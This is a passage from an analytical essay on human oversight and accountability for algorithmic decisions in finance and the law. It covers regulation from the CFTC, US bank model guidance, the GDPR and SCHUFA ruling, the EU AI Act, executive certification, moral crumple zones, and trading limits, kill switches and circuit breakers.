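Supporters, including the CFTC's chairman, Timothy Massad, argued that a regulator responsible for automated markets must be able to find out what the programs did. If a firm has overwritten its old code, investigators cannot examine it after a disruption. The special call would also let CFTC staff study an event without treating a firm as a suspect. Massad said that the agency did not want to collect code routinely.

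Christopher Giancarlo, the commissioner who voted against, objected that the special call, unlike a subpoena, gave firms no chance to contest the demand before handing over their trading code, which is often their most valuable property. He and many firms also doubted that the CFTC could keep the code safe. Hackers had recently stolen the records of millions of federal employees from another agency.

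Giancarlo became chairman in 2017, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal, Regulation AT, in June 2020. The rules it adopted that December require exchanges to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading. They contain no new right to inspect source code, though the CFTC can still subpoena it.

The Flash Crash partly supports both sides. Records of orders and trades, such as the Consolidated Audit Trail's, cannot explain why some fast traders sold just before prices fell. Code might have helped to explain this, but investigators would also have needed the settings and the incoming data, so Massad's approach required more than code. If CFTC staff had inspected the code at the firms' offices, as Casper and colleagues suggest for AI companies, this would have reduced the risk of theft, but Giancarlo's concern about the right to object would have remained.

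AI companies have made a similar case against handing over code. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues quote and call unsubstantiated. The claim is plausible if "performance" means how often the system is right, since tests and outcomes measure that more directly than code does, but it is much weaker if an auditor needs to know why the system failed.

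### How American banks validate their models

A bank can examine its own models without any such dispute, and large banks have staff who do so. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies issued new advice for this work, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). It replaced SR 11-7, which regulators issued in 2011 after the financial crisis.

Both versions of the guidance call for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. Under SR 26-2, they need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on what they find. If a validator lacks that standing, the head of lending can ignore her even when she correctly judges a model to be unsound.

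She begins with conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. The agencies recognise that evaluating a model's theory may not always be practical, and suggest alternatives such as measures of interpretability or comparison with other models. The bank could, for example, run a readable model beside the opaque one and investigate the applicants for whom their results differ most. This would miss any errors that the two models share.

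The next step, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what happened. This works for opaque models because validators can score a forecast, such as the one that about 200 of the 1,000 borrowers will default, without knowing how the model produced it. Validators then keep monitoring the model because customers, products and markets change. Monitoring is a sensible response to the problem of the new tenants, but it detects a change only after some applicants have received wrong scores.

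The agencies acknowledge that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. They also accept that a bank may sometimes urgently need to use a model before validating it, in which case it should consider extra controls, such as limits on the model's use. They advise banks to look at risks that several models share because they rely on the same data or assumptions. That advice concerns models within one bank, so following it would not have shown the quantitative funds of 2007 that their competitors held the same shares.

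Models from outside suppliers are harder to validate because the supplier may keep the code, data or method secret. The agencies say the same principles still apply, so a bank should learn what it can about the model's design and development data and check its results against outcomes. That may be enough for a well-documented model, but a bank using a secret one is in much the same position as an auditor with black-box access, except that it can also see which of its own borrowers repaid.

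The definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations. A validator who read that too literally might not check a formula like the one that halved JPMorgan's volatility estimate, although the value-at-risk model that used it would clearly count as a model.

Banks do not have to follow this guidance, which is aimed mainly at those with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for non-compliance, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. SR 11-7 was also formally only guidance, but according to American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the law on congressional review. It is not yet clear whether banks will put as much effort into validation now that the agencies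 have explicitly said they don't have to.

### What the guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 covers ordinary machine learning, such as the bank's credit model, but a footnote excludes agentic AI and generative AI, which produces text and other content. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and tell banks to rely on their existing risk management practices. The American Banker article acknowledges that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models had created uncertainty and slowed careful adoption. However, it objects that the regulators removed the old framework without replacing it, and says examiners will still ask what a bank's effective challenge is for such systems.

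The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon issue a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request imposes no rules. The consultancy CRA still described it as planned in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), dated 9 July.

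Examiners were already asking banks by June how they used AI in lending and what control they had over suppliers, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October they were also asking whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

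On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework that its examiners can use to assess generative and agentic AI. It creates no new requirements for banks. The framework recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if the system gives different answers to the same question or if a supplier can change it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Three thousand clean tests of one version cannot establish with certainty how its replacement will behave, and a system that varies its answers may later fail a test it has passed. The OCC encourages tests that use hostile inputs and tests that check for different responses to similar questions, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (the federal government's current term for advanced AI).

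It also raises the question of what suppliers disclose, including whether a bank can see what a supplier's agents are doing and will be told when they change. *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, an article by lawyers in National Law Review, advises banks to write audit rights and notice of material changes into their contracts. A small bank may struggle to get such terms from a large AI company.

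Two other federal initiatives address some of the same questions but don't settle them. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third agency behind SR 26-2, has asked for comments on AI and other new technology as part of a review of how it examines banks' computer systems. Regulators have also proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on suppliers and other third parties, which they think banks have applied too broadly. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that comments were due by 16 November 2026. Under the proposal, a bank would match its checks on a supplier to the risk and could accept some remaining risk where it has few alternatives. Like SR 26-2, the new guidance would not be binding.

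## What do laws require of the person who signs, and who is held responsible?

American banks can decline to follow the guidance on validating models, but some laws on human review are binding. In the EU, a credit decision may be unlawful if no person took part in it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

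A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

A bank can avoid these conditions by having a credit officer take part in each decision. This gives the bank a reason to employ her even if she doesn't improve the decisions, so the protection depends on how much she must do to count as taking part.

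### More than "a token gesture"

Under joint guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, companies cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority, the AP, quotes these guidelines in its draft advice, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

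The WP29 guidelines on automated decision-making under the GDPR require a reviewer to be competent to change the decision, which is possible without understanding the algorithm. The law firm Allen & Overy, in *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*, objected that few people would be qualified to fully assess how an algorithm works. If the guidelines required such an assessment, hardly any review of an opaque algorithm would count. The hotline staff in Allegheny County would probably have met the competence standard, but the credit officer probably would not, because she sees only a few fields and has no time to look for more.

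The AP suggests asking whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and, if not, whether they can get it. A person might see that a payment looks fraudulent only because somebody misplaced a comma, or that a warehouse worker clocked in late because he had been to the dentist. If reviewers are not free to decide whether such facts matter, the decision may still count as solely automated. The AP thinks that organisations can usually arrange meaningful review of algorithms that follow simple written rules, but that the complexity of machine learning can make this harder.

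Some guidance also treats frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. Green objects that this pushes reviewers to override more often, even though their overrides tend to be wrong. If the bank's model is wrong about 1% of applicants, a perfect reviewer would override it in 1% of cases. If the bank told her to override 5% to show that she was involved, at least four out of five overrides would be mistakes.

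### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) looked at the score rather than the reviewer in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that predicts how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to show her the data it held on her and to erase some she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but citing trade secrecy, it would not reveal which factors it used or their weights. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

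The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing the score is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. The agency therefore cannot rely on a signature at the bank if the person who signs nearly always follows the score.

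This test is harder to evade than a requirement that somebody be present, but it measures how much the score influences the decision, not how well staff review it. A bank whose staff follow an accurate score after careful checks could look much the same as one whose staff never open the file. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. Its reasoning also depended on the agency and the bank being separate, so it does not directly settle cases where a bank builds its own model and has a credit officer confirm the results.

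The ruling did not ban credit scoring. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the German court, which had to decide whether an exemption in national law applied.

In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency, the Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. It also held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side. Such an explanation may help the applicant more than the credit officer, because the applicant knows which debts are hers, but she has to ask for it, usually after the bank has refused her.

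Article 22 may change, but its present wording still applies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, warned that a company could then justify automation by designing a service that depends on it. She works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, whose *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that national governments appeared to have dropped this change from an early compromise text. The governments agreed their position in October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

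### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has written a more precise test into its rules, which took effect in January 2026. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the parts on automated decisions. Those parts apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, health care or lending.

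A business avoids these requirements if a person is involved in the decision. That person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An officer who glances at a score and signs would fail this test, even if her job description gave her full authority.

The definition covers evidence, competence and authority, but it sets no minimum review time and does not require the business to show that its reviewers catch errors. As in Europe, human involvement frees the business from other duties, such as telling people about the technology and, in many cases, letting them opt out. The business therefore has a reason to overstate how well its reviewers meet the definition. The rules also matter less for banks than their wording suggests, because California's privacy law exempts much of the customer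 data that a federal law already covers.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

A company that has a person oversee an AI system must still meet its other duties under the EU's AI Act. Human oversight is one of several requirements for systems the Act calls high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the aim of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The company that develops the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it.

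The Act then lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column illustrates how each duty might apply to the bank.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the credit officer might need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Error rates for different kinds of applicant, and results from many files |
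| Remain aware of automation bias | Training, and practice on files with planted errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | An account of what the score predicts and how reliable it is |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Permission to approve an applicant whom the model rejects |
| Interrupt the system so that it stops safely | A way to suspend scoring, and a procedure for handling applications meanwhile |

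The list does not require the officer to understand how the model reached each score. She also does not have to approve every output, so a human on the loop can satisfy the Act. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The main weakness of Article 14 is that it covers only what the design enables the overseer to do. A bank could supply everything in the table and still have an officer who catches one error in twenty, and the article does not require anyone to measure that rate. Being "aware" of automation bias is also a modest goal, because in research Green cites, the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

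The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 25. The second reviewer adds much less if both mistake one person for another because the two look very alike. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, although their mistakes can deprive people of their liberty.

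Companies originally had to comply with the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported during the negotiations. The EU adopted the AI part of the package on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

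Trading algorithms are not on the high-risk list, so Article 14 would not have applied to the Flash Crash seller's program or to Citigroup's order system. The EU regulates them through its financial markets rules. Somebody designated by senior management must authorise a trading algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially changes it, but the rules don't require a person to approve each order. The firm's compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work and stay in contact with colleagues who know the technical details.

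### Green's objections to human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 does. Another 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He found the documents by searching recent laws and academic and news sources. Ten of them concerned two kinds of controversial American risk score, so the counts do not measure how common each approach is worldwide. He wrote before the EU finished the AI Act.

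Green's first objection is that people cannot do what the policies ask, which most of the experiments on reviewers also suggest. None of the seven documents that called for meaningful input defined it precisely, but they suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and avoid relying on it too much. Green argues that overrides and explanations often make decisions worse, and that an algorithm changes what people pay attention to even when they mean to decide for themselves.

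Green also objects that requiring oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the COMPAS risk score in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and did not let the score determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score cannot improve sentences unless it changes some of them. If the justices doubted that COMPAS was accurate or fair enough to influence a sentence, he argues, they should have barred its use in sentencing.

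This objection would still apply even if reviewers improved. If officials became very good at correcting the errors of a system that violates people's rights, the agency would find it easier to defend using the system.

Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. The agency would first consider whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the system is, as he thinks is true of facial recognition by the police. It would then assess how much the decision needs individual judgement and how well tests support using the algorithm for that task. If people and the algorithm would decide together, the agency would need evidence that this improves decisions, first from experiments on lay people and then on the officials who would use the algorithm. It would continue to monitor their decisions after adopting the algorithm.

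The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green models this requirement on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

This would move the decision to people who can ask for months of testing. An agency's leaders would also find it harder to blame a junior official later, because they would have put their own reasons on record. But a city council may be no better at judging a complex model than the credit officer is. If the agency commissions the tests and writes the report, the council could also end up signing off on something that nobody outside the agency has checked. The proposal works best if the report makes claims that an independent auditor can test. It would need changes for private companies, which do not normally put their choice of software to a public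 vote.

### Can better design rescue oversight?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepts much of Green's evidence but thinks that oversight can work if organisations structure it carefully. It says organisations should presume that a system is acting by itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and add safeguards accordingly. The AP gives organisations questions to ask about training, workload, the order in which reviewers see information, and whether the organisation tests the process. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that agencies should test whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system. He warns that without such testing, review may become "procedural theater".

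Green calls this an open empirical question and mentions promising methods, such as having people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. The main disagreement is that the Dutch and EU advisers tell organisations how to improve review, while Green would not let an agency combine an algorithm with human review until it had shown that the review works. His rule is safer where the algorithm threatens people's liberty or income. But it could also delay a system that would make better decisions than unaided officials, so an agency should compare the risks of waiting with those of adopting the system.

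Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to start by saying which role the person is supposed to fill, and then regulate the person and machine as one system. The right to human intervention in Article 22 of the GDPR is partly meant to give people a hearing, so a reviewer may need time to listen and the power to make exceptions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more about correcting errors, so seeing whether the reviewer catches planted errors is a better test than a long conversation.

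### Certifying a system instead of its outputs

A law can also require an executive to vouch for a whole system. Under the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, a broker's chief executive must certify every year that the firm's controls on its orders comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them. The executive does not approve individual orders. The SEC found Knight Capital's certificate defective because it stated only that the firm had processes in place to comply.

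The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood. Because an executive who knew nothing could honestly sign that statement, they must also state that they are responsible for the company's controls, that they designed these controls so that important information would reach them, and that they have evaluated how well the controls work. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or twenty if the offence is wilful.

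Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, gives named executives responsibility for particular parts of a firm. When the firm breaks a rule in one of those parts, regulators can punish the executive if they prove she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken. Firms must also certify each year that certain other staff, including the people who approve trading algorithms for use, are fit for their jobs.

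These duties suit opaque systems better than a duty to sign off on each output. An executive who cannot verify a million scores can still find out whether validators have tested the model, whether they were independent, and what happened to their objections.

The best argument for such signatures is that they give the executive who signs an incentive to reduce the risk of failure, even when she cannot check the system herself. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious failure this year, independent testing would reduce that to 4%, and a failure would cost her $5 million. The tests are worth $300,000 to her (6% of $5 million). She has a reason to demand them, to protect the staff who report problems, and to refuse to sign until she sees the results.

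Suppose the bank fines the credit officer $1,000 for each wrong refusal she confirms, and 1% of the refusals are wrong. If she cannot tell which ones, each signature costs her $10 on average, or $2,400 for a day's 240 files. She cannot reduce that by taking more care in the two minutes she has for each file. She can only return every file, demand much higher pay or leave. A penalty improves a system only if the person who faces it can make failure less likely.

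### Evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley

At HealthSouth, an American hospital company, signing the new certification seems to have weighed on the chief financial officer, Weston Smith, who had taken part in a large accounting fraud. He later testified that he at first refused to sign in August 2002, but that the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, persuaded him. Smith went to the authorities in March 2003. Scrushy had also signed, but that did not make it easy to prove what he knew. He said that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

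Evidence from larger groups of companies is mixed. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their accounts. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found no significant market reaction, which suggests that investors learned little from the oaths. Hirtle (2006), at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that share prices of the bank holding companies in the group rose when their executives certified. Banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to judge, so investors may learn more from a signature on them. But share prices reflect what investors believed, so these results don't establish whether the accounts had become more accurate.

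Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies increasingly manipulated their profits through accounting estimates until the Act passed, then did so less. Manipulation through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target, increased afterwards. Executives may have kept manipulating profits but switched to methods less likely to get them into trouble. But the scandals themselves and new rules for auditors could also explain the change.

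The clearest evidence concerns a different part of the Act, Section 404, which requires managers to assess their financial controls and many companies to have an outside auditor examine them. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could delay compliance. Iliev (2010) compared companies near this threshold and found that those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but that the costs of compliance reduced the value of small companies.

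None of these studies isolates the effect of a signature on a person who could not check what she signed. Smith knew about the fraud, and the companies in Iliev's study had to do the checks as well as report on them. The results support certification combined with compulsory testing more than certification alone. If an opaque algorithm's output is wrong, there may also be no one at the firm who knows, as Smith did about the fraud.

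### The moral crumple zone

Organisations can also have an incentive to let someone with little control sign and take the blame, a role Elish calls the moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) includes the case of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly, with confusing information, from automation that had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. Blaming the crash on pilot error alone leaves out the people who designed that arrangement.

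A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Investigators found that the car's software had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash but had failed to recognise her correctly. They also found that Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and they criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Vasquez had more control than a reviewer who cannot detect an error, because she could have watched the road. But Uber had assigned her to monitor the car alone for long periods with little to do, and Bainbridge had warned that even motivated people fail at this kind of task.

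Green describes a similar division of blame in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed. The companies behind the system also blamed the investigators. The detective had done a poor job, but the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it almost exclusively on Black suspects.

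According to Green, human oversight means an organisation can take credit when an algorithm does well and blame the staff who review its results when it does badly. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out its limits, the service described the result as merely a second opinion for staff to review.

EU law partly guards against this. The GDPR places its duties on the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data, and the AI Act places its oversight duties on the companies that develop the system and those that use it. Neither law fines a credit officer for missing an error. Her employer can still discipline or dismiss her, and a record with her name on it makes this easier.

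### When is it fair to blame the signer?

We usually blame people for something only if they could have known about it and acted differently. A signer's ignorance is an excuse if finding out was impossible or unreasonably difficult, but a weaker one if the signer had the means to find out and chose not to.

The British bank TSB is an example of the weaker excuse. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, up to 1.9 million people lost access to online banking. Its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, could not have tested every part of the system himself. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 in 2023 because he had not made sure that the bank obtained enough evidence that its main supplier was ready. The supplier had sent a letter of assurance, but much of it described what the supplier expected to do. Abarca could have noticed that these expectations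 were not test results without understanding the code, and he was senior enough to ask for more evidence.

Britain's sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices under contract, had to declare accounts produced by a computer system called Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall, they could not record a dispute in the system and had to accept the figure before starting the next accounting period. Many made up the difference with their own money. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, often for theft or false accounting. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained faults that could create false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions. The declarations did not work as a check on Horizon, because sub-postmasters could not inspect the system and could not stay in business if they rejected its figures.

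The law can also make a signer repay money without finding her at fault. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a chief executive may have to repay bonuses and profits from selling shares if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million, although the SEC did not accuse him of personal wrongdoing. It seems fair to take back money he would not have received if the accounts had been right, and doing so gives future executives a reason to strengthen their controls. It would be hard to defend a prison sentence without a finding of fault.

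The credit officer did not choose the model and earns no bonus from its success. If she confirms a refusal based on someone else's debts, the bank should compensate the applicant, and the managers who allowed two minutes for each file should have to explain why. It would be fair to blame the officer if she had seen evidence of the mistake and ignored it, or had falsely stated that she had traced the debts. A form that records only "reviewed and approved" makes it hard to tell whether she is to blame. If she signed a statement that she had compared the stated income with the payslips, she would be responsible for missing a discrepancy between them, but she would not be vouching for the debts.

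## What can protect people and markets when the reviewer cannot check?

The credit officer can vouch for the payslips because comparing two figures takes no knowledge of the model. Many other safeguards, such as limits, stops and tests, also work whether or not anyone can explain the algorithm's output. Trading firms have taken this approach furthest because nobody could approve their orders one by one.

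### Limits set in advance

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets out the EU's detailed rules for trading algorithms. Before a firm deploys an algorithm, it must limit the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and the number of markets it uses. Every order must then pass automatic checks, called pre-trade controls, before it reaches the market.

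| Control | What it stops | A mistake it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | An order priced too far from the market | A huge order at a normal price |
| Maximum value or volume | A single very large order | Thousands of small orders |
| Maximum number of messages | A flood of orders and cancellations | A slow series of wrong orders |
| Execution throttle | A strategy that keeps repeating itself | A wrong strategy that runs once |

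A throttle disables the system after a set number of repetitions, and the system stays off until a designated staff member switches it back on. A person therefore has to give approval only when the system has behaved unusually.

The person setting such a limit needs to know the business rather than the algorithm. If a desk has never had a genuine order above $40 million, a limit of $60 million will stop a mistaken order for $400 million, whatever caused it, but will let through a mistaken order for $50 million. The limit caps the damage from each mistake, but many mistakes will be small enough to get through.

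The protection a limit gives also depends on which orders the firm measures. Suppose a client wants to sell 10,000 shares, and an execution algorithm sends the order in pieces of 100. If the algorithm fails to track how many shares it has sold, as Knight Capital's did, it could send a million pieces, and each would pass a limit of 1,000 shares per order. A check on the running total would stop the 101st piece. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), tells firms to check the original order, each piece and the total. ESMA, which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, wrote the briefing after a review prompted by the crash in Nordic shares on the day of Citigroup's mistaken sale in 2022. The review found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that their practices differed and were not always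 robust.

The briefing also says that a control counts as a hard block only if neither the trader nor the trading desk can override it, and that a trader must not get round it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. RTS 6 lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional cases, but the risk managers must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. Soft blocks, which a trader can override, are optional but strongly recommended. ESMA suggests that overriding one should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. Citigroup's trader might have noticed the mistake while retyping the size, but not if the trader still believed that 58 million belonged in that box.

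Limits fail most often because people set them badly. SEC Rule 15c3-5 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires American brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or that look mistaken or duplicated. But the SEC's staff leave the thresholds to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", Mondaq reports. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists weaknesses its examiners have found, including unreasonable thresholds, types of order that bypass the controls, and suppliers' tools that the broker does not understand. ESMA expects firms to count how often each control is triggered. A limit that has never stopped an order may be too high to matter, while traders will learn to ask for exceptions if a limit stops fifty good orders a day.

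Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's trading rules give a firm no reason to add a nominal reviewer. ESMA considers trading algorithmic even if a trader authorises each order before it goes out, because the algorithm has still determined the order's price, size or timing.

### Limits on trading systems that learn

RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA's non-binding briefing has a section on it. Some firms now use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which ordinary algorithms turn into orders, often with no human intervention. ESMA tells these firms to account for the full range of possible signals when they set their limits. It also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a substantial change that nobody has tested, and says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining.

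The briefing also says that trading algorithms should be explainable, and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. Explaining a large neural network's decisions is much harder than capping its position, and a cap works whether or not the firm can explain them. A firm can probably say which data the network receives and how its signals become orders, but perhaps not why it signaled a sale at 2:45.

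Staged deployment limits the damage from faults that testing missed. A firm lets a new algorithm trade one company's shares in small amounts, watches it for a week, and then raises the limits. Knight copied its new code to its servers over several days, but the orders that used it all began on the same morning, so the staging revealed nothing. Even a properly staged start can reveal only faults that appear at small scale. The three funds in the earlier example would each have passed a trial with $1 million, because their sales became dangerous only when they were large and simultaneous.

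### Kill switches

RTS 6 requires every firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw everything, though the firm does not need one physical button. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, so it can stop one algorithm without stopping the rest.

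A person needs to know only that something is wrong to use the switch. To prevent a delay like Knight's, RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds of an unusual event and a written policy on when to use the switch. Fast alerts alone are not enough. Citigroup's staff received theirs about as quickly but did not pass them on.

A kill switch also does not reverse trades the algorithm has already made. If a program buys shares and then sells futures to offset the risk, stopping it between the two steps leaves the firm exposed to a fall in prices. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to plan how they will manage their outstanding positions and to be able to shut down without disrupting the market.

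### Do trading halts calm markets?

Exchanges have their own stops, which respond to price moves regardless of who or what caused them. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes limit up-limit down, a system for individual shares that the agency approved after the Flash Crash. It blocks trades outside a band around the recent price. If trading does not return inside the band within 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. A second system covers the whole market. It halts all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% halts do not apply after 3:25 pm.

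The system for individual shares had its hardest test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy set off heavy selling around the world. Before New York opened, E-mini futures had fallen by 5%, the most the exchange allowed, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Other safeguards then delayed the opening of many shares. This disrupted exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares but trade all day like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper, but they could not calculate that value while many of the holdings had no price. Fund prices dropped and set off 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. More than 80% of the halts involved exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny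 continues after chaos of Aug. 24*.

The consultancy Cornerstone Research examined 462 of these funds for the SEC and found that 90 had at least one halt. Of those 90, only 16 had just one halt, while 50 had more than four and one had eleven. The repeated halts suggest that a pause does not always give buyers enough time to return.

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) also compares three funds that track the S&P 500. SPY and VOO stayed fairly close to the price of the futures, and the gap between their best buying and selling prices was about six times its usual size. Exchanges halted the third fund, IVV, twice. Between the halts, its gap was more than 250 times the average, and its price moved far from the value of the index.

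Since the funds held much the same shares, the comparison suggests, but does not prove, that halting one fund while similar funds keep trading can make its market worse. A halt follows a sharp price movement, so IVV must have been in trouble before its first halt, and Cornerstone called its work exploratory. Halts were also rare among the most heavily traded funds (1 of 48) and common among the least traded (66 of 287), as would happen if a shortage of buyers caused both the halts and the bad prices.

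Halting the whole market at once avoids that problem. This happened four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts worked as intended and seem to have calmed the market. Price quotes became steadier soon after trading resumed, though the index still ended those days down by 7.6%, 9.5%, 12% and 5.2%. The group consisted of exchanges, FINRA and advisers from large trading firms, so its members were judging rules they had written or traded under.

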